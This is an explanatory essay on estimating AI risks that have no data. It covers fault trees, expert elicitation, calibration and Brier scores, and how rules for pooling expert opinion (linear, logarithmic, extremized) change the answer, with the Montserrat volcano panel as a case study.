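# Quantifying AI risks where analysis is impossible: pooling expert opinion and recording risks that have no number

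## Risks that cannot be calculated and what experts are asked instead

Risk assessment means estimating what could go wrong with an activity, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Engineers and insurers usually start from records, such as counts of flights and crashes. Some risks have no such records, and for many of the harms that people fear from artificial intelligence (AI), nobody has a working model from which to derive a probability either. Governments and companies still have to decide what to do about those risks, so they ask people who know the subject. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for doing this. The organisers fix the questions in advance, collect answers (often probabilities) from each expert, and usually combine them by a stated method. For a few risks, even this does not produce a figure, and assessors can then only describe the risk, record why it has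 no figure, and return to it later.

### A risk that engineers can calculate

A nuclear reactor's safety systems need electricity. If the grid connection fails, diesel generators at the plant start up. If those fail too, the plant is in a "station blackout" and has to keep its core cool with batteries and steam- or diesel-driven pumps until power returns.

Analysts use fault trees to estimate how often this ends in a damaged core. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted "top event" to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough, and their probabilities roughly add if they are small.

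The numbers at the bottom of the tree come from counting. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, list 136 failures in 61,363 attempts to start an emergency diesel generator at US plants between 2006 and 2020, or about 2.2 per thousand. An earlier analysis, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* (2005), carries counts of this kind through to a yearly figure for the 103 reactors then operating. On average a running reactor lost grid power 0.0359 times a year, the emergency power system then failed with probability 0.00151, and the remaining defences failed with probability 0.0552:

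0.0359 × 0.00151 × 0.0552 ≈ 0.000003

That is about three core-damage accidents per million reactor-years. The analysts ran a detailed model of every plant and calculated the last factor, 0.0552, as a summary of the results.

Even this calculation relies partly on judgement. Two generators can fail from one shared cause, so multiplying their separate failure rates gives too low an answer. The analysts had to estimate how often such shared failures happen. The recorded starts included about 250 tests for every real emergency, and the generators did somewhat worse in the emergencies. The analysis also leaves out earthquakes, fires and floods at the plant. The 90% range around the result runs from about 1 in 100 million to 1 in 90,000 a year, partly because plants differ. Still, people who dispute the figure know that the main remedy is to collect more data on generators and grids.

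### Where the calculation breaks down for AI

It is easy to draw a fault tree for an AI risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) sketches one whose top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises a democratic election. The tree has branches and gates like the reactor's but no failure rates, and it is hard to see where they would come from.

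One obstacle is the lack of records. For example, people have never permanently lost control of a powerful AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by its own actions. The larger problem is that a rate for this event would have no clear denominator. The diesel rate is based on 61,363 starts, but nobody knows what would count as a "start" here. It could be a training run, a model release or a year of use. Where incidents have happened, the records are often too coarse. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI played a part. And as attackers make AI part of their ordinary work, it gets harder to find out what they could have done without it.

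An estimate also depends on the causal path, which may be unknown or disputed. The branches of the election tree are convincing fakes AND a failure of human oversight to catch them OR precise targeting of persuadable voters OR amplification by recommendation algorithms. This wording can be read in two ways. Either convincing fakes are necessary and must be combined with at least one of the other three, or targeting alone would be enough, and so would amplification alone. If each branch is given an invented probability of 10% and treated as independent, the first reading yields about 3% and the second about 20%. Counting events cannot settle which reading is right, because the disagreement is about how elections work.

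Some harms also have no agreed unit of measurement. In another example from Touzet and colleagues, an AI system that allocates health care and welfare might discriminate, leak personal data or erode public trust until there is unrest. The reactor analysts could count damaged cores, but a wrongly refused benefit and a loss of trust in the state have no common scale. Choosing one is a value judgment.

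### What an answer has to contain

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk through three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario $s_i$ gets a probability $p_i$ and a measure of damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}$$

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common shorthand "probability times consequence". Take three scenarios with losses of $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, and yearly probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Each product is $100,000, so the three risks come out equal, although a small firm could survive the first loss but not the last. Kaplan and Garrick would instead draw a curve showing the chance of losing at least a given amount. If at most one of the three happens in a year, that chance is 11.1% for $1 million or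 more, 1.1% for $10 million or more and 0.1% for $100 million. Damage can also have several dimensions, such as deaths and property. An assessor can report these harms side by side, which eases the problem of units a little, but anyone ranking the risks still needs to weigh one harm against another.

Kaplan and Garrick also answered critics who said that no list of scenarios is ever complete. They add a category called "other" and ask what probability it should have. Analysts always have one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet. This is informative after decades of running similar reactors, but much less so for AI systems whose abilities keep changing.

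Assessors can record a risk's likelihood and consequence in three forms. The table uses invented entries to show all three for the risk that, within a year, criminals will cause a major power cut by using an AI model to write phishing messages (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away access).

| Form | The same risk in that form |
|---|---|
| Quantitative | 0.5% probability, 90% range 0.05% to 3%; one million people without power for a day |
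| Semi-quantitative | Likelihood 2 out of 5, where 2 means 0.2% to 1%; impact 4 out of 5, where 4 means 500,000 to 5 million people without power |
| Qualitative | Unlikely this year. The messages are easy to write, but getting from a stolen password to the grid's controls is hard, and the judgement rests on that step |

A semi-quantitative score hides differences between risks in the same band, and a 4 is not twice a 2, which causes problems when people multiply scores or plot them on a risk matrix. Paté-Cornell (2025) writes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that purely verbal assessments do not let decision-makers compare risks consistently and usually leave out dependence, such as when one storm or one attacker defeats several safeguards together. Touzet and colleagues also prefer numbers, but they do not claim that numbers are more accurate, and they warn that people give a precise-looking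 figure more weight than it deserves. In the table, only the verbal entry includes what would change the assessor's mind, and a good assessment would attach that information to the number.

### What a probability means without a record

Paté-Cornell uses a die to separate two kinds of uncertainty. If the die is known to be fair, each face has a probability of 1/6, and the only uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the system itself. If the die may be loaded and nobody knows how, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More throws reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) distinguish a further condition, ignorance, in which nobody can give even a plausible range. Touzet and colleagues judge the uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic. Research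 could in principle reduce it, but they expect much of it to last as long as developers train models on data and cannot explain how the resulting models work.

The economist Frank Knight made a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" only for chances that people can measure, from the symmetry of a die or from a large group of similar cases. A champagne maker, for example, does not know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for one-off situations that belong to no such group, which would include most of the AI risks above. People still form estimates in those situations and act on them, but the estimates are not measurements.

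Kaplan and Garrick take nearly the opposite position. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, and they argue that people need probability precisely when data are scarce. To define such a probability, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence someone would have of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower while blindfolded. An expert who gives an AI accident a probability of 5% is therefore as confident of it as of drawing one of the first 50 coupons. An interviewer can find the expert's probability by offering the same prize on either event and changing the number of winning coupons until the expert has no preference between the bets.

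The basket shows that a belief can have a number, but judging whether the number is any good, which was closer to Knight's worry, requires a track record. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Checking this takes many resolved questions. With only ten forecasts at 70%, a perfectly calibrated person will see five to nine of the events happen about 92% of the time, so a result of five proves little. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated but no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

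The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, gives a mark to each forecast. In its common form for a yes-or-no event it is the squared gap between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, a person who believes 80% can expect to score 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by exaggerating to 100%.

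Neither test works well for rare catastrophes. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI disaster within a year at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and no disaster happens. Their scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, which are nearly identical even though their estimates differ tenfold. It would take an enormous number of such questions to tell whose estimates were more accurate. Organisers therefore tend to test experts on other questions with checkable answers, and hope that the skill carries over.

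### Errors of judgement, and combining the answers

Even people who know a subject well make predictable mistakes when they estimate numbers. The best documented is overconfidence. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students at Harvard for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity, the true value fell outside the range roughly 40% of the time. Training with feedback helps somewhat, and so does asking for reasons why the answer might be wrong. Another mistake is anchoring, in which people's estimates are pulled towards the first figure they see. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of volunteers and then asked what share of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% after the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% after it stopped at 65. An interviewer can guard against this by showing no figure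 beforehand and by asking for the highest and lowest plausible values before the best guess. In groups, people also defer to seniority, and once the most eminent person has named a number, the others drift towards it. The usual protection is to collect answers privately before any discussion.

No procedure can supply knowledge that the experts lack. Paté-Cornell advises consulting experts only on the parts of a problem where they have experience, and adds that some will slant their answers to influence the decision. Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to make informed judgements without earlier data. This seems to be the most serious doubt about elicitation for AI, because the questions that most need experts are often ones that nobody has practice answering.

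Organisers can combine the experts' answers with a formula, which is called mathematical pooling, or have the experts talk until they agree. Suppose one expert puts the chance of "loss of control" at 1% and another at 30%. A simple average gives 15.5%, which neither believes (other formulas give other figures). If the first expert meant a permanent loss of control over AI and the second meant a single system escaping its developer's servers for a day, the average doesn't estimate the chance of either event. The experts would discover this within minutes by talking, but discussion would also let the more senior or more stubborn of them prevail. Many procedures therefore combine the two methods by having experts answer privately, exchange their reasons, and then answer privately again. A Delphi study does this anonymously over several rounds.

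Sometimes the experts decline to give a number, or give numbers so far apart that a combined figure would mislead. According to *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), being unable to measure a risk does not make it high or low, and a risk that is latent today may grow as systems change. Yet managers who sort risks by score can easily overlook one that has no score, and in practice they then treat it as zero. To keep the risk in view, a written record describes the scenario, explains why there is no figure and names the person responsible. It also needs a review date, because the reason for the missing figure may no longer hold, and preferably a review trigger, which is an event fixed in advance, such as a new capability or a first incident, that reopens the assessment early.

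## How the pooling rule changes the answer

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that AI causes a certain catastrophe by 2100, and they answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. Real panels on AI catastrophe disagree about as widely, and their medians depend on whom the organisers recruit. Suppose also that the five have talked long enough to be sure they mean the same event. An organiser who wants a single figure can still get anything from 0.45% to 10.6%, depending on which standard pooling rule they use.

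### Four rules applied to the same answers

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

$$P = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

The weights $w_i$ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. With equal weights, the panel's answer is (0.1 + 1 + 2 + 10 + 40) / 5 = 10.6%. The expert who answered 40% contributes 8 of those 10.6 percentage points.

The median is the middle answer, here 2%. It would stay at 2% if the 40% expert switched to 90%, or if the 0.1% expert switched to one in a billion. In a panel this small, though, the median depends heavily on the middle expert. If the 2% expert dropped out, the median would rise to 5.5%, the midpoint between 1% and 10%.

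The logarithmic pool works with odds. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 10% is 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. For a yes-or-no event, the pool raises each expert's odds to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\right)^{w_1} \times \dots \times \left(\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{w_n}$$

With five equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the fifth root of their product. The panel's odds are 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.1111 and 0.6667. Their product is about 0.0000000153, and its fifth root gives pooled odds of 0.0273, or a probability of 2.7%.

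Taking logarithms first turns this into an ordinary average. The five log-odds are −6.91, −4.60, −3.89, −2.20 and −0.41, and their average is −3.60. On this scale 0.1% and 40% lie almost equally far from the average, so the least worried and the most worried expert shift it by about the same amount in opposite directions.

Extremizing means multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which pushes the pooled probability further from 50%. With a factor of 1.5, −3.60 becomes −5.40, or a probability of 0.45%, which is lower than four of the five answers. The organiser's choice of factor has cut the result to a sixth of its previous value, a bigger change than any one expert could cause by leaving the panel.

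| Rule | All five experts | Without the 0.1% expert | Without the 40% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 10.6% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Median | 2% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.7% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| The same, extremized by 1.5 | 0.45% | 1.5% | 0.14% |

Unequal weights also change the results. If the expert who answered 40% gets a weight of 0.4 and the others get 0.15 each, the linear pool rises to 18.0% and the logarithmic pool to 5.7%. Some organisers base the weights on experts' scores on test questions, as the volcano panel on Montserrat did.

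A drawback of the logarithmic pool is that any expert can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. One zero makes the whole product zero, so the pool is 0% however worried the other four are. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, therefore define the rule only for experts who give every possibility some chance. An organiser could replace zeros with a small floor, but the result then depends heavily on the floor chosen. If the lowest expert says zero, a floor of one in a million gives a pool of 0.68%, and a floor of one in a billion gives 0.17%. The linear pool is 10.6% in either case.

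### Splitting a risk into scenarios

Theorists have mostly compared pooling rules by their consistency properties. Marginalization matters most to anyone who works from a list of scenarios. It means the organiser gets the same total whether they pool the experts' probabilities for each separate scenario and then add the results, or add up each expert's probabilities first and then pool the sums.

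The linear pool has this property and the logarithmic pool lacks it. When a question has more than two outcomes, the logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome $x$, and rescales these means so that they add up to 1:

$$P(x) = \frac{p_1(x)^{w_1} \times \dots \times p_n(x)^{w_n}}{\sum_y p_1(y)^{w_1} \times \dots \times p_n(y)^{w_n}}$$

Suppose two experts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%. One assigns 1.9% to an engineered pandemic and 0.1% to a cyberattack, and the other does the reverse. The linear pool gives each scenario 1%, for a total of 2%. The logarithmic pool first gives each scenario √(1.9% × 0.1%) ≈ 0.44% and "no catastrophe" 98%. Rescaling these to sum to 100% gives a total of 0.88% for catastrophe. This is less than half the 2% the experts agree on, because the questionnaire named two kinds of catastrophe. *Opinion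 Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) gives a milder example, in which two people agree on a 50% chance of rain but disagree about whether it would be heavy or light.

Organisers can avoid this by pooling every event separately as a yes-or-no question, but the results may not add up. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three events, A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Pooling the odds event by event gives each event 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The organiser could rescale these to a third each, but then the probability of A depends on whether anyone asked about B and C. Dietrich and List similarly point out that if a rule respects marginalization, nobody can manipulate the probability of an event by adding other events to the agenda.

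*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) contains a decent argument against linear pooling. A man asks two professors, both strangers to him, whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also asks each for the probability that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor thinks that likely, the man should stop listening to that professor about New Jersey as well. A linear pool with fixed weights can't make this adjustment, because its answer about one event never depends on what the experts said about another. But the remedy may be to change the weights, which an organiser can do by hand.

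### Updating on shared evidence

The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. If all the experts interpret new evidence in the same way, updating their opinions before pooling them gives the same result as updating the pooled opinion.

Suppose the panel learns of a serious incident that everyone considers four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each expert should multiply their odds of catastrophe by 4. The organiser can pool the old answers and then update the result, or pool the experts' answers after they have updated. The logarithmic pool goes from 2.7% to 9.9% either way. The linear pool gives 32.2% if pooling comes first and 23.1% if updating comes first.

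The logarithmic pool manages this because the factor of 4 enters the product five times, each time to the power of one fifth, and so comes out as 4. This requires weights that add up to 1, as *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) points out. Extremizing by 1.5 amounts to using weights that add up to 1.5, so evidence with a strength of 4 counts as if it had a strength of 8. (The term sometimes causes confusion. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains it as meaning that the order of combining the experts doesn't matter. That is another property, and equal-weight logarithmic pooling lacks it too if an organiser combines two experts first and adds the third afterwards.)

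Dietrich and List defend external Bayesianity by arguing that, without it, someone who controls when news comes out can steer the group's answer. Elkin and Pettigrew are less convinced. In their example, Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. Both then learn that Sugar won. Daniel now has the better track record and arguably deserves more weight on today's race, but external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same.

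A theorem by Howard Raiffa, which they cite, explains the linear pool's behaviour. Suppose the incident had an 80% chance of happening if the catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance otherwise. The 40% expert should then have given the incident a 44% chance, and the 0.1% expert about 20%. If the organiser adjusts the weights in proportion to these figures, the 40% expert's weight rises from a fifth to a third. The linear pool of the updated answers is then 32.2%, the same as pooling first and then updating. In effect, the linear pool treats the experts as rival theories, one of which is right, and evidence changes how much to trust each of them. The logarithmic pool treats them as people reading the same evidence with different, fixed biases.

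No rule has all of these properties unless it gives one expert all the weight. János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately Kevin McConway, proved around 1980 that only linear pools meet two conditions for questions with more than two possible outcomes. The pooled probability of an event must depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and when the experts all agree, it must equal the probability they gave. Albert Madansky had already shown in 1964 that a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if one expert has all the weight.

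*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) is the standard early review of this literature. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Genest and Zidek, like the statistician Dennis Lindley, doubted that such failures matter much, because a pooled distribution is nobody's actual belief and need not behave like one. *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* (Clemen and Winkler, 1999) treats the choice of rule as one practical decision among several in designing an elicitation, which seems right. The theorems don't establish which rule is best, but they are a reason for caution about the logarithmic pool when the list of scenarios is long, and about the linear pool when the organiser expects to update often.

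### When a group should go further than its members

For a single yes-or-no question, all the averages above stay within the range of the experts' answers, but sometimes the right answer lies outside it. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, and each then finds separate evidence that favours "no" by 3 to 1, so each now says 25%. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would put the odds at 9 to 1 against, or 10%. Any average of the two answers is still 25%, which is too high. If both experts had instead read the same report, the evidence should count only once and 25% would be correct.

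The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much the experts' information overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) models this relationship. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) notes that forecasts from a close-knit team need little extremizing, and forecasts from very different sources need a lot. Most experts on AI catastrophe have read many of the same papers and heard the same arguments, so they seem closer to a team than to separate sources, although a biologist and a security engineer on the same panel may well know different things.

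*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) adds a reason unrelated to separate evidence. Near 0% there is much more room to err upwards than downwards. Suppose the best available estimate is 1% and two experts miss it by a factor of ten in the odds, one too low and one too high, so they say 0.1% and 9.2%. The linear pool gives 4.6%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1%. Baron and colleagues accept that this upward bias arguably doesn't affect averages of log-odds. For rare events this is probably the best argument against the linear pool, provided the experts' disagreement is mostly noise.

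Evidence from forecasting tournaments favours extremizing. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared pooling rules using forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. An extremized geometric mean of odds had the best Brier scores of these rules, and the best extremizing factor lay between 1.16 and 3.92. The plain geometric mean of odds also beat the linear pool and the median.

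Results from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are less clear. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.122 for the linear pool, 0.121 for the median, 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.115 for the same pool extremized by a factor of 2.5. Extremizing worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more, from 0.370 to 0.386. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than switching between any of these rules. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also raises the concern that the extremizing factor is a free choice. A factor tuned on one set of questions may be wrong for the next.

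All these questions resolved within months or a few years, and many were about fairly ordinary events such as elections. Nobody has comparable scores for one-off catastrophes decades away, so applying the same factor to them is a guess.

The push can also go in the wrong direction. Multiplying log-odds by 1.5 moves the pooled estimate away from 50%, which makes sense if the experts would start at 50% without any evidence. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, a paper on combining forecasts, notes that the push should more precisely be away from a prior probability, the estimate before anyone's special information is included. In the example of the two experts who both say 25%, a prior of 10% instead of 50% would mean that each had found evidence for the event, and the combined answer would be 50%. For the five-expert panel, a prior of 0.1% and the same factor of 1.5 give 12.5% instead of 0.45%,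 so the correction raises the pooled estimate instead of lowering it. For an event that has never happened, people disagree about the prior about as much as they disagree about the answer.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) shows how this can go wrong. The essay cites Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting tournaments, in which a good algorithm might turn a diverse group's 30% into 15% or 10%. It then argues that someone who reads ten essays, each putting transformative AI within 20 years at about 20%, should settle on a lower figure, assuming the essays draw on different sources. But this also assumes that the reader's prior was above 20%. A reader who started at 5% and was independently moved up by each essay should end up above 20%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when organisers should anti-extremize, which means moving the pooled forecast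 back towards the middle.

### Which rule suits a risk that has never happened

The case for the linear pool is that it preserves a minority's warning. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that if one expert has taken everything relevant into account, and nobody can tell which one, averaging the probabilities is exactly right. A one-in-five chance that the 40% expert is correct justifies at least 8%, whatever the others think. Probabilities are also the natural scale for decisions, because expected losses are proportional to them. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 billion and a $500 million safeguard would prevent it. On a simple comparison of costs, the safeguard is worth buying if the probability is above 5%. Of the four rules, only the linear pool gives a probability above that threshold.

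A commenter on the essay gave the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The linear pool gives about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1 in 20 million, which is much more sensible. Another commenter described a case with the same numbers in which the linear pool is much closer to the truth. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a given genetic sequence. Nine of them consider only the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up in a database, finds that it occurs in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The geometric mean would barely reflect the estimate of the only person who had checked.

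So the organiser can't choose a pooling rule from the numbers alone and has to know why the outlier disagrees. For AI risks, the reasons are often arguments that the rest of the panel has heard and rejected, which makes the 40% expert less like the person with the database. But the panel can't look up the answer as lottery players can, so its majority deserves less trust than the nine people in the lottery example.

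The usual argument for the logarithmic pool is that it responds to very low estimates. An expert who says 0.001% is making a much stronger claim than one who says 0.1%, and may have a good reason for it. If the panel's lowest expert changed their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the logarithmic pool would fall from 2.7% to 1.1%, while the linear pool would stay at 10.6%. This sensitivity helps when the expert has, say, failure rates for the relevant equipment. It looks like a weakness for unprecedented events, because the pool is most sensitive to differences between very low estimates, and no realistic track record can show whether an expert can tell 0.1% from 0.001%.

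An extreme probability doesn't always reflect strong evidence, either. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of predicting 20 coin flips. Someone who knows nothing about the coin gives every sequence a probability of about one in a million. Giving a particular sequence 10% is less extreme, but it would require knowing something remarkable about the coin. Similarly, if the natural starting point for AI catastrophe is close to zero, a less extreme probability may be what needs explaining.

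The median is easy to explain, and a few wild estimates at either end have little effect on it. But it would still be 2% if the two most worried experts were certain of disaster, so it is a poor summary for a decision-maker whose main concern is a bad surprise.

The linear pool seems the better starting point when the experts hold rival theories of an unprecedented risk, and the geometric mean of odds when they share a theory and differ mainly because of noise. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling in a similar situation, where experts have reviewed the same articles and the aim is to find their common ground. For experts with independent evidence, Lohn uses Dempster's and Yager's rules, which also represent ignorance. Extremizing is hard to justify for unprecedented risks without a defensible prior and some idea of how far the experts' evidence overlaps.

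### What to publish when the rules disagree

Since the choice of rule can change the answer by more than a factor of 20, a single pooled figure hides too much. The organiser should publish every individual answer, without names if the experts want anonymity. Readers can then apply any rule they like and see whether the answers are spread evenly or split into two groups. The organiser should also publish at least two pools, preferably one linear and one logarithmic because they react so differently to outliers. The main rule should be chosen before the organiser sees any answers, so that it isn't picked for giving a convenient result.

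The report also needs the spread of answers. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss rules that represent the group's opinion as a set of probabilities instead of a single figure. In the simplest case, the set includes everything between the lowest and highest answers, which for this panel is 0.1% to 40%. This range accurately summarizes the disagreement, but it is too wide to settle most decisions, and one extreme answer can widen it. Also reporting the range of the middle three answers, 1% to 10%, helps a little.

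An entry for the panel might read: "Five experts answered 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The linear pool is 10.6% and the geometric mean of odds is 2.7%. The safeguard is worthwhile if the probability is above 5%, so the decision depends on how seriously we take the expert who answered 40%, whose reasons follow."

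## The Montserrat volcano: weighting experts by test questions

One way to decide how far to trust an expert who answers 40% is to test the whole panel. Everyone first answers seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, and the experts who do well get more weight on the questions that matter. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method of this kind, the "classical model", at Delft University of Technology. It began as a tool for risk assessment at the European Space Agency, and analysts have since applied it to nuclear accidents, dams and food-borne disease. Scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat adopted it in 1995, when they had to advise the authorities about an erupting volcano.

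### Advice during an eruption

The scientists wanted to avoid a repeat of 1976, when the authorities on nearby Guadeloupe evacuated people for several months, expecting a volcanic eruption that never came. The volcanologists had argued with each other in public and lost much of their credibility. Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo later proposed using Cooke's method in the next crisis. That crisis began in July 1995, when the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active after 400 quiet years.

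Aspinall (2006) reports in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* that the organisers hurriedly wrote a few seed questions in the first weeks. One asked what percentage of deaths pyroclastic flows (fast avalanches of hot gas and ash) had caused worldwide, and another asked what a well-known evacuation had cost. The questions tested people's reasoning about hazards more than their scholarship. More than 70 scientists and technicians worked at the observatory over the next ten years, and nearly all took the test. Aspinall counts this as an advantage because local technicians and junior scientists would have had little say in an ordinary hierarchy.

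In March 1997 the organisers asked five scientists in the UK and ten observatory staff how long the eruption would last, how likely explosions were, and whether a crumbling crater wall would fail catastrophically. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) describes the method as experimental and warns against taking the answers too literally. The mean estimate for the eruption's duration was 2.4 years, with an upper end of about 50 years. This estimate is hard to judge even now, because the eruption paused several times and the right answer depends on which pause counts as the end. Wadge, Voight and colleagues, in *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, list five phases of lava extrusion, the first ending in March 1998 and the last in February 2010.

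In June 1997 a pyroclastic flow killed nineteen people inside the exclusion zone. That December the scientists used their elicited probabilities to simulate casualties. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory put the chance of at least one death in the next six months at 9–13% if people stayed where they were living. Strict exclusion, which in the model meant moving the last 134 people out of one area, would reduce this to 0.35–0.5%. The chance of 50 or more deaths would fall much less, from 0.3–1.0% to 0.2%, because a very large eruption would also reach the areas further north.

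A Scientific Advisory Committee took over the work in 2003. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) reports that it usually met every six months and judged 10 to 30 scenarios, mostly for the year ahead. The committee once gave a 34% chance, with a range of 6% to 66%, that the next significant development within a year would be fresh lava. Each assessment was valid only until the next "significant event", which triggered a review. The committee held its 30th meeting in November 2025, according to Discover Montserrat's *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30* (2025).

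The authorities moved the zone boundaries many times, but Aspinall and Wadge can trace few if any of those decisions to specific advice, partly because officials never formally explained their reasons to the committee. Most of the decisions were still consistent with the assessed level of risk. Several later flows came close enough to populated areas that they could have hurt people if officials had not restricted access, and the volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and the chapter's publication.

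### From seed questions to weights

For each seed question, an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second (the median) and a 95% chance of falling below the third. These quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

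The analyst counts where the true answers landed and measures the mismatch:

$$T = 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

$N$ is the number of seeds, $s_k$ is the share of true answers that fall in bin $k$, and $p_k$ is the expected share (an empty bin adds nothing to $T$). The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large by luck. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only an approximation when there are few seeds.

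With ten seeds, four experts might do as follows:

| Expert | True answers per bin | $T$ | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every range contains the truth | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Two ranges miss, one on each side | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident: six ranges miss | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| Biased: the truth is always below the median | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 16.0 | 0.001 |

The expert with two misses scores higher than the one with none, because a 90% range should miss occasionally. Oddly, this means that someone who knew all ten answers could raise their score from 0.55 to 0.83 by deliberately getting two wrong. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) mentions critics who object that the calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule, meaning one under which honest answers always give the best expected score.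 Aspinall argues that the complete weight, including the cut-off described below, is proper in the long run, though ten questions is a fairly short run.

An expert could also get good calibration from ranges too wide to be useful, so the second ingredient is an information score. For each question the analyst sets a background range that covers all the experts' figures and the true answer, plus a margin of 10% on each side. If $r_k$ is the fraction of this range that bin $k$ takes up, the expert's information on that question is

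$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

and the score is the average over the questions. On a background range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 give 0.55. Quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 give 1.15, so halving the width roughly doubles the score.

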